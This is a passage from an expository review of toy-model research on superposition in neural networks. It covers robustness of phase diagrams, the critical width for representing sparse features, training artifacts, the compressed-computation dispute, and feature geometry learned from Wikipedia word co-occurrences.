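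Lad and Kostolansky point out that half of tanh's range is useless here, because the correct outputs are never negative. The result also makes sense in terms of interference. Suppose a feature's own signal is 1 and an overlap leaks −0.3 into another feature's output. ReLU turns the leak into 0. Tanh turns it into −0.29 but reduces the signal to 0.76, so the leak grows relative to the signal. The activation function therefore has to weaken the leak more than the signal, which not every nonlinear function does.

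An activation function can reduce interference without removing negative values. Cubing, for example, turns −0.3 into −0.027 and leaves 1 unchanged. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved that, for the cube and certain other functions, overlapping directions are better when inputs are very sparse. They also proved that once p exceeds roughly 1/m³, the best network improves on an output of all zeros by at least the order of mp^(1/3), compared with pm for directions that do not overlap. The guaranteed advantage shrinks as features become more frequent. For a broad class of distributions, the improvement can't exceed the order of m, which leaves a gap between the bounds. Their theorem covers only equally important features, so it doesn't address the importance axis of the diagram.

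Lad and Kostolansky also compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. Only ReLU produced the plateaus at 1 and 1/2. For the sigmoid and SoLU, they report nearly 20 features per dimension with very sparse inputs, which can't be an actual count because the model has only ten features for each dimension. They presumably used D*, which estimates the number of features from the lengths of their directions. A sigmoid needs large inputs to produce outputs close to 0 or 1, which would lead to long directions and inflate the count. This also makes the missing plateaus harder to interpret, because D* relies on represented features having lengths near 1.

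### What agreement between models is worth

Varying a model's assumptions to see which results remain is called robustness analysis. The ecologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for it in 1966. All models contain false simplifications, but if several models with different simplifications give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates this with predator-prey models. In the simplest one, the average ratio of predators to prey is proportional to the growth rate of the prey divided by the death rate of the predators. A pesticide that harms both species lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the prey gain relative to their predators. The model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. When ecologists add a limit on how many prey the environment can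 support, the endless cycles disappear, but the effect of the pesticide remains.

In the toy networks, the three regions and their order are like the pesticide effect, and the plateau at 1/2 and the polyhedra are like the cycles. Weisberg's next step is to find the structure that the agreeing models share and state the result as a conditional. Here, the conditional might be that if a layer has fewer dimensions than independent features, and making features rarer reduces interference faster than it reduces the benefit of representing them, then sufficiently sparse features go from being ignored, to sharing dimensions, to having their own dimension as their importance rises. Tanh doesn't contradict this, because making features rarer in a tanh network doesn't reduce interference faster than the benefit.

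*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) distinguishes changes to a model's parameters, to its structural assumptions and to the whole framework. Sweeping density and importance changes parameters, while replacing the activation function or the task changes structural assumptions. Houkes and colleagues stress that failures can be as informative as successes, because a result that disappears helps identify the assumption it depended on. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their polyhedra were partly specific to their network, and the results from the quadratic network support that suspicion.

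Agreement between models may not be evidence about real networks. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that comparing it to agreement between measuring instruments is misleading. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes each reading. No language model caused the two phase diagrams to agree, so their agreement needs another explanation, and the truth of the result doesn't automatically provide one. Houkes and colleagues report a broad consensus that robustness alone is not evidence about the world. Its defenders claim only that it can raise confidence in a result if the assumptions shared by all the models are reasonably realistic.

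The original and quadratic networks share at least two important assumptions, independent features and squared error. The quadratic calculation needs independence to remove all the averages of products of different features from the loss, so that the loss separates into one bracket per feature. The fourth power of the features matters because the error is squared, and a different measure of error would depend on other properties of the data. Replacing the ReLU tests neither assumption, so the two diagrams would agree just as well if the three regions depended on one of them.

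## Widening the hidden layer: from partial to full representation

Most of the sweeps so far varied the data or the activation function. Guo and colleagues instead varied the width of the hidden layer, m, in the original ReLU network with n = 10,000 equally important features. Every feature had the same density, p, and an average of E = np features were active in each input, with E set to 50 in the main experiment. The values of active features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Every training step used fresh data, which rules out the memorization that occurs with small datasets.

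### Identical features in two groups

In wide networks, training gave all 10,000 feature directions nearly the same length. In narrow networks, the directions split into two groups, one with lengths around 1 and one with lengths close to zero. The biases split the same way. Nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another, so a narrow network must drop features at random. All directions started with a length of 1, so narrow networks began by representing every feature and lost most of them during training.

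Guo and colleagues call the two outcomes partial and full representation. The critical width is the smallest m at which the lengths form a single group.

To count the represented features, they used the participation ratio:

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k regardless of that length. For example, three directions of length 1.2 give 18.66/6.22 = 3. The squared Frobenius norm, which Elhage and colleagues used for the same purpose, gives 4.32, because it approximates the number of directions only when their lengths are near 1.

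The count r was larger than m at every width, so even the networks that represented only some of the features used superposition. At a density of 0.005, pairing an extra feature with an existing one always lowers the loss, for the same reason as in the two-feature network.

As the networks became wider, the represented fraction r/n rose smoothly until it reached 1, which is why Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous. Here r/n is the order parameter, the physics term for a quantity that distinguishes two phases. Strictly, the boundary is sharp only in the limit where E and m are both large and n is much larger still, so that adding one dimension is a negligible step.

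The evidence for a continuous transition is good but incomplete. Ten runs with different random seeds gave almost identical results, and longer training changed nothing. But physical systems usually fluctuate more near a continuous transition, and these networks hardly did. The variation in r/n between runs increased only mildly below the transition, and the variation in the loss showed no peak near it. The researchers did not try to locate the critical point precisely.

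### The critical width

The loss for two or three features can be worked out by listing the possible arrangements of their directions, but this is impossible with 10,000 directions. Guo and colleagues instead treated the overlaps between directions as random.

**The noise.** The readout for a feature picks up a small contribution from each of the roughly 50 active features. The sum of many small, unrelated contributions is approximately bell-shaped, so its variance is enough to describe it. When many directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. The average square of an active value is 4/3, which makes the variance of the noise

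E × 4/3 × 1/m ≈ 67/m

If the network drops a feature and always outputs zero for it, the error is the feature's average squared value, 4/3 × p, or about 0.0067. This error is the same at every hidden layer width.

**The cost of storing a feature.** On a typical input, 9,950 features are inactive and should have an output of zero. A negative bias suppresses most of the noise on them, and for very sparse inputs the best bias is about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations of the noise below zero, which is 3.3 here. (All logarithms are natural.) Longer directions make up for the signal that the bias removes, but only on average, because the bias subtracts a fixed amount while a longer direction multiplies. The error that remains depends on σ², the variance of the active values, which is 1/3 here:

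2σ²E² log(n/E) / (nm) ≈ 0.88/m

The two costs are equal at a width of about 132. But this is too low, because every additional stored feature also adds noise to all the others. If a fraction f of the features is stored, each stored feature has a cost of about 0.88f/m, so the average loss is

0.88 f²/m + 0.0067 (1 − f)

Because the first term contains f², the cost of adding one more feature is twice the average cost of a stored feature. The loss is lowest when f = m/265, until f reaches 1 and there are no more features to add. The general formula for the critical width is

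m* = 4σ²E log(n/E) / (1 + σ²)

For values between 0 and 2, the factor 4σ²/(1 + σ²) is 1, which leaves E log(n/E) = 50 × log 200 ≈ 265.

In their comparisons at E = 50, Guo and colleagues count networks with 350 or more dimensions as fully representing, so the estimate is only roughly right. The derivation assumes that the noise is small, but at a width of 265 its standard deviation is 0.5, half the average value of an active feature. The formula also implies that the critical width grows as the active values become more varied, whereas in the trained networks it shrank. The researchers got the right trend when they minimized the approximate loss numerically, without the further simplifications.

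The dependence on E has better support. The researchers mapped r/n over many combinations of E and m, and the transitions lined up once they divided each width by E log(n/E). The numerical version also predicted the number of represented features at each width quite accurately. It searches for the lowest loss without any training, so the agreement suggests that narrow networks drop features because this lowers the loss, not because training gets stuck.

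### Two laws for the loss

The simplified formula also shows what additional width achieves on each side of the boundary:

| Width m | Features represented | Loss, compared with representing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10% | 95% |
| 132 | 50% | 75% |
| 265 | 100% | 50% |
| 530 | 100% | 25% |
| 1,060 | 100% | 12.5% |

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so the loss barely changes with m and is proportional to E. Above the critical width, all of the loss comes from noise. It falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. It also grows roughly as E², because more active features mean both more noise and more values for the noise to distort. The trained networks followed both laws but deviated from the table's middle column. The formula implies a constant 38 features per dimension up to the boundary, but in the trained networks r/m changed with width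 and was highest near the transition. A constant ratio would require log(n/E) to be very large, which isn't achievable in practice.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) had already found the 1/m law in a similar toy network, and report in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models follow it too. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule, which in the strongest case pushed every direction towards a length of 1. The later networks had no such rule and were free to drop features. In these networks, the law starts to apply at the critical width.

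Only the lengths of a network's directions show when it has started to represent everything. A bend in the loss curve is not enough. Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which all directions had to have the same length, so none could be dropped, and these networks' loss curves bent in much the same way.

### Large networks described by three numbers

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024), which gave an earlier solution of the large network, also used identical features but let the network learn separate matrices for compressing and reconstructing them. The product of the two matrices is a table of how strongly each feature affects each output, and this table became more uniform as n grew. In one network with 512 features at a density of 0.045, each feature's effect on its own output was close to 1.29, and every bias was close to −0.18. The table's other entries looked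 like noise, with about the same total strength for every output.

The loss of such a network depends only on the strength of the signal, the bias and the variance of the noise. The variance has a minimum set by m, n and p. To test whether anything else matters, Cowsik and colleagues hand-built a table of weights that reaches this minimum. Its regular, fractal pattern resembles a Persian rug and looks nothing like the trained weights, but its loss was practically the same. For large networks with identical features, the exact arrangement of directions therefore hardly affects the loss, whereas in two dimensions a pentagon and a hexagon have clearly different losses.

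Their loss laws agree with the later ones. The loss per feature is proportional to p when m/n is far below p, and to p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors, when m/n is far above p. They also proved that no other function applied separately to each output could improve on the second law by more than logarithmic factors. The change between the two laws occurs around m/n = p, where m = E, so it matches the critical width except for the logarithm.

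Cowsik and colleagues assumed that the network treats all features alike, so a very narrow network would reconstruct all of them almost equally badly. In the 2026 experiments, narrow networks instead represented some features well and dropped the rest. Most of the input is missing from the output in both cases, so the loss is nearly the same, and a good match between predicted and measured loss can't show which description is correct. The measured lengths settle the question, at least for networks that share one matrix.

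Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved that a network with a cube in place of the ReLU can achieve an improvement on the order of pm³. This is also the most such a network can achieve, because the cube of a dot product in m dimensions is itself a dot product in m³ dimensions, so cubing gives the network the equivalent of at most m³ dimensions. The total to be recovered is on the order of pn, so if n is far larger than m³, most of the input stays unrecovered, however sparse it is. With a cube, the width needed for full representation would therefore have to grow at least as fast as the cube root of n, even with very few active features. In the ReLU formula, n appears only inside a logarithm.

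Their other ceiling, on the order of m, holds for any function applied separately to each output. In the simplified ReLU formula, the improvement below the critical width, added up over all features, is

(2/3) m / log(n/E)

or about 0.13 per dimension at E = 50. This is below the ceiling by only a logarithmic factor. The comparison is informal, because the theorem assumes values spread symmetrically around zero and the ReLU networks had only positive ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that training would find the intricate arrangement behind their proof for the cube, which they built with the theory of finite fields.

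### The match with compressed sensing

The expression E log(n/E) was already known from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If only k of n numbers are nonzero, on the order of k log(n/k) random weighted sums are enough to recover all of them exactly. The hidden vector h = Wx also consists of m weighted sums of a sparse input. In compressed sensing, recovery fails abruptly when there are too few measurements, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether the phase changes in their networks were connected to this failure.

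The 2026 result is a partial answer. The two boundaries scale in the same way, but compressed sensing and the toy network behave differently at them. The standard method in compressed sensing solves an optimization problem for every input to find a sparse list of numbers that fits the measurements. It recovers the input exactly above the boundary and fails below it, and the weighted sums stay the same on both sides. The toy network reads out its features in a single step and always makes some error. Below the boundary, it changes the weighted sums, leaving out some features so that it can still read the others.

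The theorem that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for on/off features is a closer comparison, since it uses the same single-step readout. It allows about m/log n active features, so the required width is again proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithm. That limit applies to random inputs, and a guarantee for *every* input with up to k active features requires a much larger width. For directions that all overlap equally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived the exact limit on k, which grows only as the square root of m when n is much larger than m. With 10,000 features, guaranteeing 50 active ones would take about 4,950 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for purely linear readouts, where the width required for this guarantee grows almost as k².

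The critical width therefore concerns average error. A network just above it represents all 10,000 features in a few hundred dimensions, but will decode some combinations of 50 features incorrectly. Random training inputs rarely contain these combinations, so the errors have little effect on the loss.

### Features that are not identical

Guo and colleagues also varied feature frequency, making the density of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^ε. The transition remained for moderate values of ε. Narrow networks tended to represent the more frequent features, and the critical width rose because storing the rarest features was worthwhile only in wider networks. In networks that represented every feature, the frequent ones also received a larger share of the dimensions and less noise.

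As ε grew, the two groups of lengths moved closer together. At ε = 2 they had merged even in narrow networks, with lengths decreasing steadily from the most frequent feature to the rarest. This left no gap between represented and dropped features, and so no transition. The researchers consider the transition well defined up to about ε = 1. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this kind of law, with an exponent near 1. If a language model's features did too, they would be at the edge of this range.

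The critical width also depends on how features occur together. It rose when the number of active features varied more from input to input, even though the average stayed at 20. Inputs with many active features are noisier, and storing a feature is less worthwhile if it often has to be read when noise is high.

### Two phase diagrams and the word "phase"

In the two-feature diagram, the extra feature's weight jumps at the boundary, which Elhage and colleagues called a first-order phase change. In the diagram for wide networks, the represented fraction changes smoothly. The diagrams differ because the first tracks a single feature and the second tracks a whole population. Even in the wide networks, each feature is either represented or dropped, with hardly any lengths in between. Widening the network moves a few more features from dropped to represented, and each one changes the fraction by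 only 1/10,000. With two features, the fraction can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it can't rise smoothly.

With two features, the slope of the lowest loss drops suddenly where a different solution becomes the best. The simplified formula for wide networks instead has only one best solution at each width, which shifts gradually as m increases until all features are represented. The slope of the loss is the same on both sides of m = 265, and only the curvature jumps. Physicists would call this a second-order transition.

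Other sweeps have used "phase", "transition" or "regime" for still other changes:

| Sweep | Setting varied | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, two features | importance and density | the best weight for one feature | jumps |
| Scherlis and colleagues, high kurtosis | importance | one feature's capacity | rises gradually from 0 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | number of training examples | the most probable polygon | one polygon overtakes another |
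| Henighan and colleagues | number of training examples | whether the network stores examples or features | passes through a disordered range |
| Guo and colleagues | width | the fraction of features represented | rises gradually to 1 |

With sparse, identical features, the networks used superposition on both sides of the critical width, and crossing it changed only whether they left some features out. The critical width is therefore not the boundary that Elhage and colleagues hoped to use for removing superposition, which would separate networks with superposition from networks without it.

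## When a sweep shows an artifact of training

Most phase diagrams come from trained networks, so each point depends on the training procedure as well as on the settings along the axes. A poor procedure can create a pattern in the diagram that the settings alone would not produce.

### Superposition with room for every feature

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such a pattern while reproducing the superposition phase diagram. Bal trained 84 networks with 20 hidden dimensions and equally important features. The networks had 20, 40, 80 or 160 features (one to eight per dimension) and were trained at seven sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with three random seeds per setting. A feature counted as dedicated if its dimensionality was above 0.9, and as superposed if its dimensionality was between 0.1 and 0.9.

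With 20 features in 20 dimensions, the network can give each feature its own dimension and reproduce any input perfectly, however sparse, so it has no need for superposition. Yet in the first sweep, about 8 percent of these features counted as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 percent at 0.99. On a map, this would look like evidence that sparse features share dimensions even when there are enough for all of them.

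Bal had trained each network for 1,500 steps. After 8,000 steps, the superposition was gone. Every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero at every sparsity.

The artifact arises because rare features rarely produce a training signal. At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature is active in one input out of a hundred, so 1,500 steps contain only as many examples of it as 15 steps with dense inputs. A fixed number of steps therefore under-trains the sparse networks. The loss formula also suggests that training is slow to correct negative overlaps between features. Some are present from the start, because the initial directions are random, and ReLU keeps them from adding to the loss unless both features are active. At the same sparsity, any given pair is active together in one input out of 10,000, so training has few examples from which to correct its overlap. Both effects are strongest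 at high sparsity, where theory also predicts real superposition, so the false result looks plausible.

Bal trained the networks at the affected settings for more steps and published a corrected table. With 40 features, the dedicated share falls from 100 percent for dense inputs to 26 percent at a sparsity of 0.3 and 2 percent at 0.6. With 80 or 160 features, about half are still dedicated at 0.6 and none are at 0.8.

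But the corrected table also contains an impossible result. It classifies all 160 features as dedicated when inputs are dense, although 20 dimensions can give at most 20 features a dimension each. This happens because Bal's formula omits a scaling step. Elhage and colleagues scale a feature's vector to length 1 before projecting all features onto it. Omitting this step divides the feature's dimensionality by the squared length of its vector. With dense inputs and 160 features, the dimensionality and the squared length both average 1/8, and dividing one by the other gives 1.

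The same formula helped create Bal's third regime, "diffuse sharing". With 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped them all. But Bal found that their average squared length was 1.40, so the network did represent them. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives about 0.11 on the original scale, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if they shared the space evenly. By the original measure these features are in superposition, though each overlaps slightly with many others rather than strongly with one.

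The under-training result holds despite this problem. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, the loss can reach zero only if no directions overlap, whatever formula one uses to describe them.

### The best solution and the usual one

More training steps help a network that is slowly approaching a good solution, but not a network stuck at a bad one. The usual remedy for getting stuck is to train several networks and keep the best. Elhage and colleagues took this furthest in an experiment on networks with ten features and five hidden neurons that also had a ReLU on the hidden layer. They trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity and showed only the one with the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, neurons in these selected networks went from representing one feature each to representing several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. The researchers write that typical solutions were often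 similar, but that selecting the best revealed more structure.

Keeping only the lowest-loss run at each point can make a rare outcome look normal. Suppose one training run in 100 finds the arrangement with the lowest loss. With 1,000 runs per point, at least one will almost certainly find it, and the diagram will show an arrangement that about 99 percent of the networks don't have. With ten runs per point, the chance of finding it is only about 10 percent. The diagram can therefore change with the number of runs, even though that number isn't on either axis.

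A diagram that keeps the best of many training runs estimates which arrangement has the lowest loss at each setting. It is the right one to compare with a calculated optimum, and it can reveal a solution missing from a list of candidates, like the one McGrath found by calculation for two features in one dimension. A diagram of typical outcomes shows what one training run will probably produce, given a particular optimizer, starting point and number of steps. Predicting what a large network will learn requires the second kind, because developers can't train a large language model 1,000 times and keep the best.

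Readers can convert one kind of diagram into the other only if researchers report how often the selected arrangement occurred. Shi and colleagues describe one study for which this information is available. The study trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Across its sweeps, only about 8 to 54 percent of the trained networks had the arrangements it analyzed.

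Sometimes no run produces the predicted arrangement. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to recover the original features from compressed data by describing each input with a few learned directions. The synthetic data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Some features were nested, so that one could occur only with another, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". For two such features, the best solution provably merges them, with one direction for the parent and one for parent and child together. Plascencia asked when a trained autoencoder would merge features this way and when it would recover them all.

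In 200 training runs across ten settings, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none merged a pair of features by the study's criterion. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used 12 to 28 times as many active directions as there were active features, and most of the learned directions were far from any true feature. Plascencia concludes that the phase diagrams of trained autoencoders and of best solutions are different objects. These results don't prove that training missed the best solution, because the proof about best solutions covers only two features and an idealized way of choosing the active directions for each input.

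### Why losses at different sparsities are not comparable

Changing the sparsity changes how often several features are active at once, so each sparsity level is a different task, and some tasks are easier. We therefore can't identify badly trained networks by looking for unusually high loss along the sparsity axis.

Loss can fall as inputs become sparser even when a network has learned nothing. A network that always outputs zero has a loss per feature of p/3 at density p, which is 0.33 for dense inputs and 0.0033 at a density of 0.01. Bal calls a loss of 0.136 low for 160 features at a sparsity of 0.99, but an output of all zeros would have a loss of 160 × 0.01/3, or 0.53, so Bal's network still has about a quarter of that loss.

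Dividing the loss by the density p removes only the most obvious part of the difference. Two equally important features stored as an opposed pair have a total loss of p²/3, which leaves p/3 after the division. With the same weights, the result is ten times smaller at a density of 0.01 than at 0.1 because the two features are active together less often. Researchers have to test two networks on the same data to compare them, but they can judge a single network against a simple baseline on its own test data.

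### The compressed-computation dispute

A baseline was central to a dispute about whether a small network can compute more functions than it has neurons. A network's ability to store many features in few dimensions does not answer that question, because computing with features requires more than reading them back.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted a network with a known structure to test a method for splitting trained weights into parts. They trained one with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. For each input x, the target output was x + ReLU(x). With one neuron per function, the network could compute 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. Ignoring a function adds an average of 1/6 to the loss when its input is active, so this naive solution has a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The trained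 network had a lower loss and seemed to compute all 100 functions. The researchers called this "compressed computation" rather than the established term, "computation in superposition", because they suspected that their network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

The cause of the good result was in a part of the network that nobody was trying to study. A fixed random table spread the 100 inputs over 1,000 numbers. A residual connection carried these numbers past the neurons and added them to the neurons' output, and the same table turned on its side then converted the sum back into 100 outputs. The residual connection should have supplied the x in x + ReLU(x) and left only ReLU(x) to the neurons. But the random directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation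 is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons were in effect learning a different target:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M, which mixes the inputs, corrects for the leaks. The loss fell because the network learned to correct them, even though this would seem to give the neurons more to compute.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the naive solution disappeared for sparse inputs. They then varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again.

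This left open the possibility that mixing only helped the network find a good solution during training. Braun and colleagues had suggested this explanation, according to the 2025 forum post of the same title that preceded the paper. To test it, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and kept training it without mixing. If the network had learned to compute 100 functions, it should have kept its advantage at least for a while. Instead, its loss immediately returned to the naive level.

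The original setting was close to the most favourable one. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, where the sweep showed the largest advantage. Braun and colleagues write that they chose 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive baseline there, so they may have unknowingly selected for the side effect, although the forum post calls the match a coincidence.

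The puzzle about sparsity arose because Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues tested every network across a range of sparsities, they found two distinct solutions. Networks trained on sparse inputs responded to all features about equally well, while those trained on dense inputs computed half of the functions accurately and hardly responded to the rest.

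Shi and colleagues point out that the curves in this critique come from single runs without error bars, and that all the papers in the dispute share a senior author. The explanation is also incomplete, because the weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone, without training, beat the naive baseline but did not match the trained network. Still, the experiments that removed the mixing, varied it, and switched it off after training all support the same cause.

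In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, their network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the naive solution's. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly, and ten seeds gave nearly identical results.

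They also found that the network does this by activating each feature's own combination of five to seven neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

A researcher writing as Linda showed why the exponent matters so much by working through a simpler case in a forum post the same month. Three on/off features pass through two dimensions, one feature is active at a time, and the readout is linear. If the network drops one feature, its error is 1 on a third of the inputs. If it uses the 120-degree triangle with the best scaling, all three outputs are wrong by 1/3 on every input. The average squared error is 1/3 either way, since 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. With fourth powers, the triangle's loss is 3 × 1/81, or 1/27, while the loss from dropping a feature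 is still 1/3. In this case, concentrating the error and spreading it are equally good only when the exponent is 2.

The post's opening sentence goes too far in extending this to "any type of toy model of superposition". Elhage and colleagues got superposition with squared error in all their ReLU networks, including one that computed the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. Those networks applied a ReLU to their outputs, which removes negative interference. The compressed-computation network has no such ReLU, so interference in either direction increases the loss even when only one feature is active. This probably explains much of the difference, although nobody has tested it by changing only the final ReLU.

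The claim therefore does not hold for the original network, but a modified network probably does what the original seemed to do. Nobody knows yet whether deeper networks, or networks trained on more realistic tasks, learn the same solution.

### Choosing checks

Training longer is the easiest check, and it doesn't always change the results. Guo and colleagues extended some runs to 50,000 steps and got the same results. Plascencia doubled training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates at the most promising setting, and the typical match between learned directions and true features (1 would be perfect) rose from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to the optimizer settings that researchers normally use gave 0.739. Slow training is therefore unlikely to explain the results in these cases.

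Changing the seed shows how much the outcome depends on the random starting point, but it can't reveal a fault that all runs share, such as too few training steps. Jermyn's repeated runs of the memorization experiment agreed with each other but not with the published numbers, because some setting in all of them differed from the original experiment.

Removing a suspected cause is a stronger test if nothing else changes. In the autoencoder study, increasing the number of nested pairs had little effect on how well the learned directions matched the features. But it also made the child features rarer, from one input in 32 to one in 1,024, so the result doesn't show that nesting by itself is harmless.

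A setting with a known answer can expose unsuspected mistakes, but only those that affect the results at that setting. The networks with as many dimensions as features exposed such mistakes for Bal. They could not reveal the error in the dimensionality formula, because their fully trained directions have length 1, and the correct and incorrect formulas give the same number at that length. Dense inputs with 160 features would have exposed the error, since at most 20 of the features can have a dimension to themselves.

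## From independent invented features to real text and trained networks

Longer training and better baselines can remove artifacts from a sweep, but the data are still invented. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of neurons that have one meaning and neurons that have several. They thought a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail, might also carry over. They called the other results "much more uncertain", especially the geometry and the jumps during training.

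They based this forecast largely on a resemblance between their toy networks and language models. One toy network computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, and many of those neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that excited such a neuron most would think it had a single meaning. Researchers had already described neurons like this in language models. The resemblance is encouraging but limited evidence, because neurons can acquire several meanings without superposition.

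Later work tested the forecast more directly, by making the toy data more realistic and by measuring trained networks.

### Features that occur together

In the basic experiments, features occurred independently, which real features rarely do. A picture that contains fur probably also contains ears and eyes. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with correlated sets of features. In each input, the features in a set are either all zero or all active, though their values still vary independently. They also made anti-correlated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

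In the two-feature calculation, if the features are always active together, either both are zero or both are active, so each loss is p times its value for dense inputs. With equal importance and zero biases, the opposed pair has a loss of p/3, which is no better than dropping one of the features. Pointing both features in the same direction has a loss of only p/12. Because all these losses are proportional to p, making the features rarer never helps the opposed pair relative to the alternatives. If the two features are never active together, the opposed pair makes no errors at any density.

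The trained networks arranged features in a way that fits this arithmetic. When there was enough room, they placed correlated features at right angles to each other. With less room, they placed them side by side, so that the overlap was positive. With even less, they merged two correlated features a and b into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Anti-correlated features tended to end up opposite each other.

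In one experiment, a network represented six features, grouped into three correlated pairs, in two dimensions. With very sparse inputs, the network still arranged the features in a hexagon, and the correlation put the two members of each pair at neighbouring corners. As the inputs grew denser, the members of each pair moved closer until they shared one direction, and the solution matched that of principal component analysis.

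A larger network with two sets of correlated features kept each set's features almost at right angles, although the network as a whole used superposition. If this holds in real networks, simple methods such as principal component analysis might work on a narrow range of inputs where only one set is active. Elhage and colleagues warned that this would not be enough for claims about safety, which have to cover all inputs. They also noted that if correlations determine which features share a neuron, separately trained networks may group the same features together. Researchers then couldn't detect polysemantic neurons by looking for groupings that differ between networks.

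### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Linked pairs are still a crude imitation of language, where each word tends to occur with many others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the original ReLU network but replaced the invented data with Wikipedia text. They removed very common words such as prepositions and made each of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words a feature. Each of the about 1.6 million training inputs covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for every word that appeared in them and a 0 for every other word. The researchers still knew every feature exactly, but word frequencies and co-occurrences now came from real text.

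Interference is noise when features are independent, but it can carry information when they are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. It can represent them with the same vector, of length 1/√2. When the words appear, each adds ½ to its own output and ½ to the other's, so both outputs are exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It works without a ReLU and would fail only if one word appeared alone, when both outputs would be ½.

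This solution also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length near 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of represented features. If the network instead projects its input onto m principal components, the squared lengths add up to only m, however many features it covers. Weight decay should therefore favour the projection.

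Prieto and colleagues first tested when a ReLU network uses each method by training it on twelve invented features that behaved like months, each tending to occur with its neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions it used opposed pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to avoid any positive overlap, which may be why the switch happens at six.

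In a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions trained on the Wikipedia data, the months also formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the learned directions reproduced that order. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words usually accompany. Words also formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. These clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions, weaker with 800, and distinct again when the researchers added weight decay.

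The network uses both methods to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It reconstructs the word very poorly when it is the only one in the input, but the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contain it. When related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias keep its output low, which prevents a false positive.

Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words were recovered by each method in a network with 800 dimensions. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the recovery threshold. Filtering, the mechanism from 2022, therefore still accounted for most of the recovered words.

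Among the related words that the researchers examined, they found circles and clusters instead of regular polygons. But the maps that show the clusters mainly preserve which words are neighbours, not the angles between their directions, so they would not reveal a pentagon of five unrelated words. Regular shapes are clearly not the general rule on real text, though some could remain among the thousands of words that depend on filtering.

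The clusters also need careful reading because even words that the network reconstructed badly lay close to words with related meanings. A word's position near related words shows that the network has learned what the word goes with, but not that the network can tell whether the word is present.

Clusters and circles appeared again with a different collection of web text, where the days of the week formed a circle. They also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to report which words it had seen so far.

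Circles can also form without words that occur together. Networks trained to add numbers modulo 113 arrange the numbers in a circle, although no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. These networks represent the sine and cosine of an angle because they use them to do the addition, and plotting the two values against each other produces a circle. In a similar experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, and it learned something close to a map. Such shapes display the values of a few ordinary features and don't require superposition.

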